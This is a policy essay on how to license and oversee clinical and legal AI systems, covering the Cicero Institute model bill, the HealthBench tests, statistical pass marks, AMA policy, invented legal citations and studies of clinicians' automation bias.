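### Licensing the company

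*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, would have states license companies to deliver clinical services through AI. These companies would be a new type of health care provider, called an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider".

The institute argues that people will use AI for health care whatever legislators do, and that long waits and closed rural hospitals already harm patients. It would rather people use AI that is licensed and covered by malpractice insurance than unregulated consumer apps. It also argues that states can do this without federal help, because they already regulate the practice of medicine.

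Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the latest version, 2.1, which the institute posted on September 25. A company starts with a two-year provisional licence and gets a full one when its performance matches or exceeds that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". At the highest level of autonomy, its software may diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human involved in each case.

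Under the full text of version 2.0, from August, the state could confine the service to certain counties during the provisional period, limit the number of patients, or require doctors to review a certain number of cases. But the geographic and volume limits wouldn't apply to patients if a doctor confirmed that they lived in a shortage area, had several chronic illnesses or couldn't see a suitable clinician in time. In a rural state, these exceptions could cover a large share of the people the service was meant for.

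The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. If it missed the deadline, the company would receive a provisional licence automatically after swearing that it met the insurance, safety and other requirements. Under the August text, this licence would last for up to 90 days, or until the state decided. The provision is meant to stop officials from blocking applicants by ignoring them, but patients could spend three months in the care of a system that no official had finished examining.

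The bill makes new restrictions hard to adopt. Any rule that materially narrows what AI providers may do would need the votes of two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor. In the August version that means six of nine members, so any four could block a rule. Four seats go to licensed health professionals, one to a member of the public, and four to experts in fields such as health technology, AI, ethics and patient safety. No other licensing board could restrict reliance on a licensed AI service.

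Friedman complained that doctors had captured medical licensing, and the Cicero bill tries to prevent a repetition by requiring that oversight protect public health and not the incomes of existing professions. Nonalgorithmic, a publication by Azra Bihorac, replies that the bill's own provisions plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies. The reply is fair because AI companies will care about these rules even more than doctors do, and the bill has no comparable protection against them.

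The damages cap is the clearest benefit to the companies. While a company holds a provisional licence and substantially complies with the rules, an injured patient could recover only a limited amount for harms such as pain and suffering. Each state would set the limit. The cap wouldn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and patients could still recover all their medical costs and lost earnings. Children and retired people would lose most, since they have little or no lost income to claim. The cap would also apply in the first two years, when people know least about the system.

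Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together state legislators and businesses to write model bills, has a nearly identical text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. As of June 2026, that text was a draft submitted by a member. It becomes official ALEC policy only if the legislators on the council's board approve it.

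The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would change federal drug law so that an AI system could qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The state involved would have to authorise the system, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or otherwise authorise it. A 510(k) clearance would meet the FDA requirement, and the bill adds no exam or supervised period of its own. A Republican introduced the bill in the House on January 7, 2025, and it was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it.

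### Who holds the licence when the model changes?

A doctor who learns a new technique is still the same person with the same licence, but a developer can change a model so much that last year's exam results no longer apply to it, or run thousands of copies at once. The three proposals differ in what they attach the licence to.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and co-authors | Cicero Institute |
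|---|---|---|---|
| What the licence covers | A developer's base model | A particular model in a particular setting | A company and its AI services |
| Who grants it | Ideally, a new federal board | A new federal office | A state agency |
| Evidence required | Tests of each ability, then a supervised pilot | Median exam scores, then supervised work | Human-level performance under a provisional licence |
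| Later checks | Tests every year | Renewal every one or two years | Performance reports every year |

*FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025) reports that under the Bressman proposal, developers would obtain a licence for the base model, and the licensing authority would define its scope. One exam could then serve many products, but two products built on the same model can behave quite differently because their makers give them different instructions and connect them to different records. Bergman made a similar criticism of a White House plan for voluntary review of powerful models, saying that review happens at the model layer while clinical risk "lives at the deployment layer". A hospital's own vetting would catch some of the differences between products, though a small clinic may have nobody to do it.

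Bergman's licence for a particular setting deals with this problem but creates a lot of work. If 100 clinics used a model that its developer updated every three months, the federal office could face 400 decisions a year about that model alone. It would have to accept one clinic's evidence for another, or let some updates through without a new review.

Bressman and colleagues criticize how device rules handle updates, and neither annual tests nor renewals fully resolve that problem. A developer that changes its model monthly could release eleven versions between one annual test and the next. Regulators could require a new licence for each version, but that would bring back the delays that licensing was supposed to avoid. Otherwise, they need a rule for which changes require a new test. The FDA already uses predetermined change control plans for this purpose, and a licensing board would probably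 need something similar.

If a company holds the licence, the licensee stays the same after an update, and patients know whom to sue. Licensing the company gives less assurance about the software, since a company with a good record could replace the model behind that record. The August version of the Cicero bill partly addresses this by limiting the service to what the company has validated. It also requires the company to keep a record of every version for two years, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and instructions, so that officials can reconstruct a decision.

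However, the record-keeping rule doesn't cover components the company can't access, and the bill gives general-purpose language models from other developers as an example. A company that builds its product on such a model could preserve its own instructions and still be unable to reproduce the answer a patient received. The two-year retention period is also short where patients have three years to sue.

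Utah officials are considering a rule that would treat everyone who controls an AI system as a health care provider if the system acts before a clinician reviews its output, so the rule wouldn't depend on finding a single licensee. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language from November 24, which is not law. The draft would cover the developer and anyone able to configure or disable the system. A patient could recover full compensation from any one of them. Hospitals would have to record which version of each tool they were running.

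This would spare patients from having to work out which company caused the error. But under the Utah draft, a hospital that only adjusted some settings might have to pay for a fault in the underlying model and then try to recover the money from the developer.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "licence". The American Medical Association uses "licensure" for permission to perform a defined clinical function, and says it doesn't mean a licence to practise medicine.

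### What suspension deters

Suspending a doctor protects that doctor's patients and gives other doctors a reason to be careful. Software has no income or reputation to lose, so only the protection of patients carries over directly. That protection could be stronger than it is with people, because one order could stop every copy of a faulty model on the same day.

Deterrence would have to work through the people who build and sell the model. A start-up that earns all its money from one clinical service has good reason to avoid suspension. A large developer that sells a general model across industries might barely notice the lost revenue, although an entry in a public database of disciplined models could hurt its sales elsewhere. Liability therefore matters more for AI than for doctors, who also risk losing their careers.

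Nonalgorithmic argues that a doctor's licence binds a person, whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice, whereas the Cicero licence binds a company while software makes the decision. Under the bill, companies whose software takes clinical actions must name a doctor as medical director, but this role doesn't automatically make the director liable for what the AI does. The objection is right about explanation, because a company can describe how it tested a system without being able to say why the system gave one patient the wrong advice. It is weaker on deterrence, because the executives who decide how much to spend on testing respond to fines and lost revenue.

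Insurance needs to grow with the number of patients. The August version of the Cicero bill suggests cover of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. For a doctor with 2,000 patients, $3 million is $1,500 per patient, but for an AI service with 200,000 patients it is only $15. The bill directs officials to consider scale, so its drafters probably saw the problem, but it sets no formula. The company must also post a bond, which could be as small as $50,000.

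Suspension also becomes more harmful as an AI system succeeds and patients come to rely on it. If the rural clinic depended on its system, switching it off could leave patients with nobody to see, and a regulator might tolerate poor performance to avoid that. Bressman and colleagues suggest milder penalties, such as probation or a required fix, and a hospital could withdraw permission for a single function. The Cicero bill requires each company to plan for losing its licence and to transfer patients' data to a successor custodian within 72 hours. This would preserve the records but would not replace the care the system provided.

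### Who could examine the system?

The editorial published with the Bressman proposal called it "a clever thought experiment". Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, thought the proposal might provide useful flexibility, as an alternative to FDA clearance or alongside it. They also named two obstacles: deciding who is responsible for a system and making sure regulators have enough expertise.

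The second obstacle is serious for the state medical boards that might handle discipline. They know how to judge whether a doctor's decision was reasonable. To judge an AI system's mistake, they would also have to work out whether it came from the base model, a recent update, the hospital's settings or missing data in the patient's record, and few boards have staff who could do that.

Bressman would have the FDA assess models before release and health systems that already have AI expertise run the residencies. Bergman would use developers' fees to fund a specialised federal office, which would set standards with help from the organisations that accredit hospitals and residency programmes. Both proposals are plausible for the supervised period, since experienced clinicians can review an AI system's cases much as they review a trainee's. They are less convincing for the exams, because the organisations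 Bergman names have spent decades testing people rather than AI systems.

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told Medscape that a model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another, so examiners need tests designed for AI and can't simply adapt the ones doctors take. This is a stronger objection to Bergman's exam requirement than to Bressman's separate tests of each ability. In Bergman's scheme, supervisors would have to catch whatever the exams missed, which is another reason to make the supervised period long.

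Examiners would also need to know what counts as a pass. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asks whether 95 percent accuracy is good enough for software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or whether 80 or 70 percent would do. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said. Comparing the system with human clinicians helps only after someone has measured how well clinicians do the same task.

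Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard have made a similar proposal, which Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*. They suggest that a national board, run jointly by government and private organisations, could certify AI systems and withdraw certification. They acknowledge that this would take considerable research and money, as well as new organisations that understand both medicine and the technology.

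States may start licensing before any of this exists. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Bressman calls Utah's trial a "flawed regulatory playbook" and wants states that experiment with licences to set clear standards themselves rather than leave the terms to developers. Under the Cicero bill, a state would have to write those standards and recruit people able to apply them while the 90-day limit was running on each complete application.

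## Letting measured performance decide

A regulator could also rely less on formal status and more on results. An AI system would get a task because it had done that task well in tests, and would keep it only as long as its results held up.

Clients rely on credentials because they lack information about how well a professional performs, but someone who can measure how often a system overlooks a dangerous drug interaction doesn't need to infer that rate from an exam. Measuring a doctor this way is hard because most doctors see too few similar patients for a fair comparison. A developer can run a model on 5,000 written cases in an afternoon and repeat the test after every update.

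The results then describe the version in use, whereas an annual licence may have been granted to an earlier one. Testers can give the system and doctors the same cases and compare how well they do. If the results get worse, a hospital can stop using the system without proving that anyone broke a rule. Established practitioners would also find it harder to keep out a competitor who does better work, as Friedman complained licences let them do. The Cicero Institute defends its provisional licence on similar grounds, arguing that medicine has advanced through supervised use, measured outcomes and revised standards rather than by waiting for certainty.

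Anyone who judges purely by results has to accept that the results may favour removing the doctor. Venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, health technology executive Neal Khosla and oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, who also co-wrote Bergman's licensing proposal, argue that AI alone could outperform doctors, even those who use AI. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* contrasts their view with a survey by Sermo, a social network for doctors. Of the physicians surveyed, 99 percent said doctors should keep the final say over AI recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage routine decisions without oversight. The survey measured the opinions of doctors, who have a stake in the answer. But the Khoslas and Emanuel are making a prediction, and both Khoslas earn their living from technology companies.

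### How close a test comes to the work

| Test | In medicine | In law | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Choose the right drug from five | Choose the rule that governs a contract | Finding the relevant facts |
| Cases graded by experts | Answer a worried parent's message | Draft a memo on a dispute | What the reader does next |
| Comparison with professionals | Model and doctors answer the same cases | Model and lawyers review the same contracts | Whether either did well enough |
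| Outcomes | Survival, symptoms, hospital stays | Money recovered, penalties avoided | Why things turned out as they did |

Exam questions are cheap and have agreed answers, which helps explain why models' bar and medical exam scores get so much attention. Tests lower in the table come closer to what clients care about, but they take longer and cost more. Graded cases are a compromise that developers now use heavily.

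### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the model must answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate checklist, or rubric, for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations the physicians had listed.

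According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. The score is the points earned as a share of the maximum possible. In an invented example, someone writes that they have crushing chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining possible causes clearly, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 4 for asking about medicines. A reply that only says to call an ambulance earns 10 of 25 points, or 40 percent, while one that does everything else but never mentions an ambulance earns 60 percent.

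The physicians who write a rubric can reduce this problem by choosing the points carefully. OpenAI also offers a subset called HealthBench Consensus, which uses only 34 criteria. Several physicians have validated these criteria, which cover critical behaviour such as sending emergencies to hospital.

Doctors can't grade thousands of replies every time a developer changes a model, so OpenAI uses another model, GPT-4.1, to grade them. Its grades matched doctors' grades about as often as doctors' grades matched each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That makes the grader usable, but the standard is low wherever doctors often disagree.

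In OpenAI's published results for its 2024 and 2025 models, GPT-4o scored 32.0 percent on the full test and the later o3 scored 59.8 percent. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored 0 and o3 scored 31.6 percent. Yet all seven models in the comparison scored between 82 and 93 percent on the Consensus subset. If the pass mark were 80 percent, all seven would have passed on that subset but none on the full test.

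Average scores also reveal little about a model's worst answers, which matter because a patient with chest pain gets only one answer, and it may be a bad one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, notes that models' worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower, and that they were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

OpenAI's newer test, HealthBench Professional, covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. At least three physicians reviewed every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). In about a third of the examples, physicians were deliberately trying to make a model fail. Testers usually report length-adjusted scores, according to LLM Reference, presumably because a long answer can earn points by mentioning everything.

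Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built the test, also had physicians do every task in their own specialties, with web access and no time limit. GPT-5.4 running inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals, scored higher than the physicians, GPT-5.4 on its own and every other model. The same model therefore scored differently depending on the product around it, which supports the FDA's idea of testing the finished product.

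This is better evidence than the original HealthBench comparison, in which GPT-4.1 and o3 also outscored doctors, because these physicians worked in much better conditions than they would in a busy clinic. It is still a comparison of written answers. OpenAI said it wanted HealthBench scores to reflect real-world impact, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, but neither test measures what happens to patients.

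### Judging AI by what happens to patients

In a 2024 JAMA article, John Ayers, Nimit Desai and Davey Smith of the University of California San Diego argued that regulators should judge AI by patient outcomes. According to DAIC's *Paper Calls for Patient-first Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2024), they wanted federal agencies to evaluate AI tools that affect care much as they evaluate drugs, by whether patients feel better, function better or live longer. They were responding to a White House order, since revoked, that directed the health department to plan for equity, safety, privacy and quality in medical AI but did not mention outcomes.

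Their main example was a widely used system for predicting sepsis. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, and the team wondered whether hospitals would have chosen it if regulators had required outcome trials. The example is a strong argument for independent testing but a weaker one for outcome trials, because counting missed cases was enough to expose the problem. Discussing the same system in the Penn LDI interview, Bergman drew the narrower lesson that hospitals must measure results on their own patients, whatever the vendor reports.

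The team's better example is the chatbots that some hospitals use to help answer patients' messages. Doctors could rate every reply as excellent without learning whether heart failure patients then needed less hospital care. Desai suggested comparing standard care with and without the chatbot, and said that such studies won't happen unless regulators give companies a reason to run them.

Such trials can be very large. If a tool reduced the death rate from an illness from 10 percent to 9 percent, a trial would need about 13,500 patients in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The developer might replace the model several times before the trial ended. The JAMA paper acknowledges that its proposal would be a heavy burden and may be unnecessary for some uses. Outcomes are even harder to use in law, because a case can take years and good lawyers lose weak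 cases.

### Pass marks and margins

Whichever test a regulator chooses, someone must decide what result is good enough. A system can meet an overall pass mark and still fail the most important cases. If 20 of 1,000 test cases are emergencies, a system that mishandles all 20 and gets everything else right scores 98 percent. A separate pass mark for emergencies would fail this system, but 20 cases are too few to judge most other systems reliably.

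A system that falls short of the pass mark can also pass by chance. Suppose the pass mark is 90 percent and a system would get 87 percent of cases right in the long run. On 100 randomly chosen cases, it has about a 23 percent chance of passing. On 1,000 cases, the chance is well under 1 percent. But if the developer gets five attempts, each on a fresh set of 100 cases, the chance of passing at least once is about 74 percent.

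A regulator may prefer to compare the system with professionals. The system might not need to outperform them if it is cheaper or available at night. A non-inferiority margin is the largest amount by which the system may be worse and still be acceptable. Let *a* be the AI system's error rate, *h* the professionals' error rate and *d* the margin. The system passes if the entire 95 percent confidence interval for *a* − *h* lies below *d*.

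Suppose the AI system and a group of doctors each mishandle 10 percent of their cases, and the margin is 3 percentage points. If each handled 500 cases, the interval runs from about −3.7 to +3.7 points. The system fails despite matching the doctors on these cases, because its true error rate could still be more than 3 points higher than theirs. With 1,000 cases each, the interval narrows to about 2.6 points either way, and the system passes.

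How large the margin should be depends on how much extra harm people will accept in return for lower cost or easier access, so statistics can't determine it. A 3-point margin allows up to 3,000 additional mistakes per 100,000 patients. The human standard also has to stay fixed. If each new version only has to come within 3 points of the previous one, quality can slip, as it can along a chain of FDA predicates.

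### Why small tests miss rare harms

Serious errors may be too rare to show up in a test of a few hundred cases. Suppose a system makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, and reviewers check *n* independent cases without finding one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent:

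(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 cases with no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1 in 100. At that rate, a service with 100,000 patients a year would make 1,000 serious errors. After 3,000 cases with no serious error, the upper limit falls to 1 in 1,000, or 100 errors a year. Reviewers would need 300,000 such cases to lower it to 1 in 100,000.

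If a system makes a serious error once in every 1,000 cases, there is a 74 percent chance that 300 cases will include none, and a 5 percent chance that even 3,000 will include none. Quotas of reviewed cases, like those in Utah's trial of AI prescribing, are therefore much better at catching common errors than rare ones.

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if reviewers recognise every error and the test cases resemble those the system will handle later. Good performance on three hundred routine refills for healthy adults is very weak evidence that the system can safely handle a patient with kidney failure who takes ten drugs.

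### The American Medical Association's framework

In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, released a framework for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction. The AMA holds that these systems must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*) and keep performing well once they have it (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). The framework's four questions deal with the tasks an agent may perform, the situations in which it may perform them, and who is accountable for its actions.

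Because the AMA defines licensure as authorisation for a particular function, an agent would gain or lose authority one function at a time. For example, an agent that had earned permission to adjust blood pressure medicine for adults who measure their pressure at home would need new evidence before doing the same for pregnant patients. If its results worsened, it could lose permission to adjust the medicine but still schedule follow-up tests.

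The AMA doesn't treat good results as sufficient, since it also wants to know who is accountable. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that the AMA followed the framework with a more detailed account of who should bear responsibility when clinical AI fails.

The evidence principle is hard to reconcile with another AMA position. In August, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on the role of physicians, and Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes the AMA as adamant that humans can't be replaced in clinical care. But if authority depends on evidence, the evidence might someday favour letting an agent perform some function without a doctor. The August framework allows individual tasks to change while physicians keep their central role, which is a defensible view of who should be in charge, but one that no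 test result could count against.

### When the seller runs the test

Requiring evidence leaves open who decides how much is enough. Developers have reason to want a lower threshold than doctors whose work is at stake. Patients may also disagree, depending on what other care they could get. A public agency could set the threshold, but if it also banned systems that fell short, passing its test would become a kind of licence. It would differ from ordinary licensing only in how quickly permission ended when results got worse.

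OpenAI designed HealthBench, recruited the physicians, supplied the model that grades the answers and sells some of the systems that score best. These overlapping roles don't make the scores wrong, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the original test so that others can check its work. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the code, lets anyone run the test on another model. The tester chooses the grader, which is GPT-4o mini by default, so two people can get different scores for the same model.

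Publishing a test also makes it easier for developers to train on it, even by accident. A secret test avoids this, but outsiders then can't check whether its questions are fair. An independent body could keep most questions secret, publish a sample and charge developers for testing. It would need protection from pressure by the developers who paid its fees, since they would prefer a lenient examiner.

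Sellers can also choose which results to publish. The developer with five attempts at a 100-case test could report only the one pass. Medical journals try to prevent this in clinical trials by requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients, and regulators could ask AI developers to register their tests in advance too. The AMA already wants independent third parties, not developers, to judge whether an AI tool is explainable, according to its *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to safety claims.

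Withdrawing trust when results fall requires someone to notice the fall. Assessments of AI agents go out of date quickly as the agents evolve (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Suppose an update raises a system's rate of serious errors from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and a hospital reviews 500 cases a month. The hospital has a 22 percent chance of finding no serious errors in the month after the update. Finding one wouldn't show that the system had become worse, because about 39 percent of months before the update would also have had at least one. The hospital would need several months of reviews, or a much larger sample, to be reasonably sure of a decline.

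## Relying on a licensed human who answers for the AI's work

A hospital may need months to notice that an AI system has got worse, and patients harmed in the meantime will want to know who is responsible. Under the fourth approach, the doctor or lawyer who used the system is responsible. They hold the licence, treat the AI as a tool and answer for its output as they do for the rest of their work.

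### The case for trusting a person

Suppose an AI tool recommends that a patient stop taking a blood thinner two weeks before surgery, the surgeon agrees, and the patient has a stroke. The family can ask the surgeon to explain the decision, and their lawyer can question the surgeon about it under oath. The state medical board can restrict the surgeon's licence, and a malpractice insurer will usually pay if a court finds negligence. The AI tool can also give a reason when asked, but that reason may bear little relation to how it produced the recommendation.

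The boards, courts and insurers already exist, whereas the proposals to license AI would need new offices and examiners. These existing institutions also cope well with changing technology. A doctor remains responsible for the patient even if a developer replaces the model overnight, and answers for advice taken from a general-purpose chatbot just as much as for advice from a cleared device. The risk of a lawsuit also gives the doctor a personal reason to check the tool's advice.

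A professional may know things that nobody entered into the software, such as that the patient nodded at every instruction without understanding it. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. In the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Philip Bernard, who chairs an association committee on AI, wants a physician actively engaged in every clinical decision. He predicts that replacing doctors' decisions with AI would break down the relationship between doctors and patients.

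### The AMA's policy on licences and titles

In June 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, considered three resolutions on autonomous AI. The AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), a preliminary record of the meeting, gives their wording. One called for laws against using AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing. Another would have had the AMA draft model laws to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the state licensing authorities, from enabling licences for AI "providers". The third instead asked that an appropriate body license autonomous clinical AI, which would operate under direct physician supervision.

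A committee recommended the ban and a study of licensing. The delegates kept the study and the committee's title, "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence", but replaced the ban with conditions. Autonomous and semi-autonomous tools must work within a physician-led team "at the direction of the treating physician" and have transparent, auditable data showing that they are safe and effective.

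The AMA announced that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, which is stricter than what its delegates adopted. Under the adopted text, a doctor could plausibly "direct" a tool to adjust a patient's insulin for a month without approving each change.

In November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The press release adds "don't call it doctor" and distinguishes supporting health care from practising medicine. The policy is consistent with the AMA's October framework, since an AI agent might be allowed to refill a prescription without being considered a doctor.

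Titles matter because patients assume that anyone called "doctor" has been through medical school and answers to a board. Some states have passed laws against AI posing as a licensed professional, but a rule about titles doesn't determine how closely a doctor must supervise the tool. As Friedman would have pointed out, the AMA's members also benefit from rules that require a doctor, so the policy needs better support than the profession's endorsement.

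### Lawyers' duties and invented citations

In July 2024, the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' group, issued national guidance on generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model ethics rules that most states have adopted in some form. It applies lawyers' existing duties to the new tools and creates no separate category for AI.

Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do. They must protect clients' secrets, which can mean getting informed consent before entering confidential facts into a tool that learns from them. Partners and managers must set policies and train their staff. The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, so a brainstormed list of arguments needs less checking than a brief for a judge. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes entering facts may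 charge for that time and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved.

Courts enforce the duty to check. A lawyer who signs a filing in federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support. Some courts have added explicit rules. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

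Penalties are often modest. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse", then fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course. The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks such cases, told AFP that the lawyers' credibility is ruined, but that some still win because they were right on the merits. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that invented citations also waste the other side's money and may damage the reputations of judges falsely credited with the opinions.

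Charlotin's database lists court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, including a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't include invented citations that nobody noticed. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor, the database had 2,184 cases worldwide on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The worldwide total was up about 60 percent from 1,352 in April.

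People representing themselves accounted for most of the US cases, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), so the total isn't a count of disciplined lawyers. If they still account for most, fewer than 750 of the US cases involve lawyers. Nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers caught before filing, so the database can't be used to measure how often human review works.

Incidents involving invented case law show that review can fail even when checking is easy. A lawyer can find out in a few minutes whether a case exists, and fines for citing invented cases have been in the news since 2023. Paying for a specialised product doesn't remove the need to check. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) lists AI products from Westlaw and LexisNexis among the tools named in the cases. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh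 and colleagues that found invented or unsupported material in 17 to 33 percent of answers from leading legal research tools. Those tools have changed since the tests, and today's rates may be lower.

Social Science Space found that invented citations were the most common problem, followed by others such as misrepresented precedents and false quotations. A misrepresented precedent is harder to catch than an invented citation because the case exists, so someone has to read it to find the error. In litigation, the opposing lawyer and the judge may read it. But contracts, letters of advice and prescriptions usually have no opponent checking them for mistakes.

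### How often clinicians catch a wrong answer

Medicine has better evidence on human review, because researchers can plant errors and count how many clinicians accept them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's, and the researchers had made that rating wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases. When the rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20 percent in the least experienced group and 46 percent in the most experienced.

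A reviewer who can see an AI tool's reasoning may still miss its errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants diagnosed written cases of patients with breathing failure and were right 73 percent of the time without AI. A good model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. A deliberately biased model, which might for example diagnose pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, lowered it by about 11 points. When image explanations showed what the biased model was relying on, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference was too small to count as evidence that the explanations helped.

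Training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six cases with access to suggestions from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group scored about 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the other group.

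These experiments probably exaggerate some problems and understate others. The participants couldn't examine a patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and no real patient would suffer if they were wrong. But the suggestions were wrong in 30 to 50 percent of the AI-assisted test cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. In practice a doctor might see hundreds of good suggestions before a bad one, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

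### Overseeing a diagnostic AI

Google researchers designed a form of oversight to avoid some of these problems. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes their AI system, g-AMIE, which separates the patient interview from the medical advice. g-AMIE asks about symptoms and history in a text chat, while a second program checks each of its replies and removes any individual medical advice. The system then writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads these later, along with the full transcript if needed. The physician can edit the text, send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation, and remains accountable for the decision.

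The researchers tested this on 60 simulated cases with trained actors as patients. They compared g-AMIE with two groups who followed the same rule against giving advice. One group was physicians with less than five years of independent practice, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Physicians with at least five years' experience oversaw g-AMIE and both groups. Independent physicians then rated the results.

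The AI system, g-AMIE, outperformed both groups at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans. The final decisions after oversight were also better when the overseer reviewed the AI's work. Overseeing g-AMIE took less time than physicians had needed for a full consultation in earlier research.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the test didn't reproduce normal practice and probably underestimated the clinicians, who can usually advise patients while interviewing them. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the young physicians on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to this way of working.

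The study is good evidence that a physician can use an AI system's notes to reach sound decisions quickly, but weaker evidence that the physician will catch the system's mistakes. The quality of the final decisions differed depending on who did the interview, so the experienced doctors overseeing the work did not repair every poor draft. In one example from the study, the AI's note didn't mention that the patient's next steps might require hospital care.

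### When review makes results worse

A reviewer can also change a correct answer into a wrong one. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. After review, the error rate is

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

so review reduces errors only if *ac* is greater than (1 − *a*)*f*.

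Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's wrong answers and changes 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, review lowers the error rate to 6.8 percent. If a better model is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 2.5 percent. Review would lower the better model's error rate only if the reviewer corrected wrong answers at more than 99 times the rate at which they made right answers wrong.

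Ezekiel Emanuel and co-authors made a similar argument in an August 2026 opinion piece in JAMA. They wrote that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and managing chronic disease, and that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes. They also expect doctors to lose skills from relying on AI, which would lower *c* over time. Whyte told Axios in response that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine, which he called "an art".

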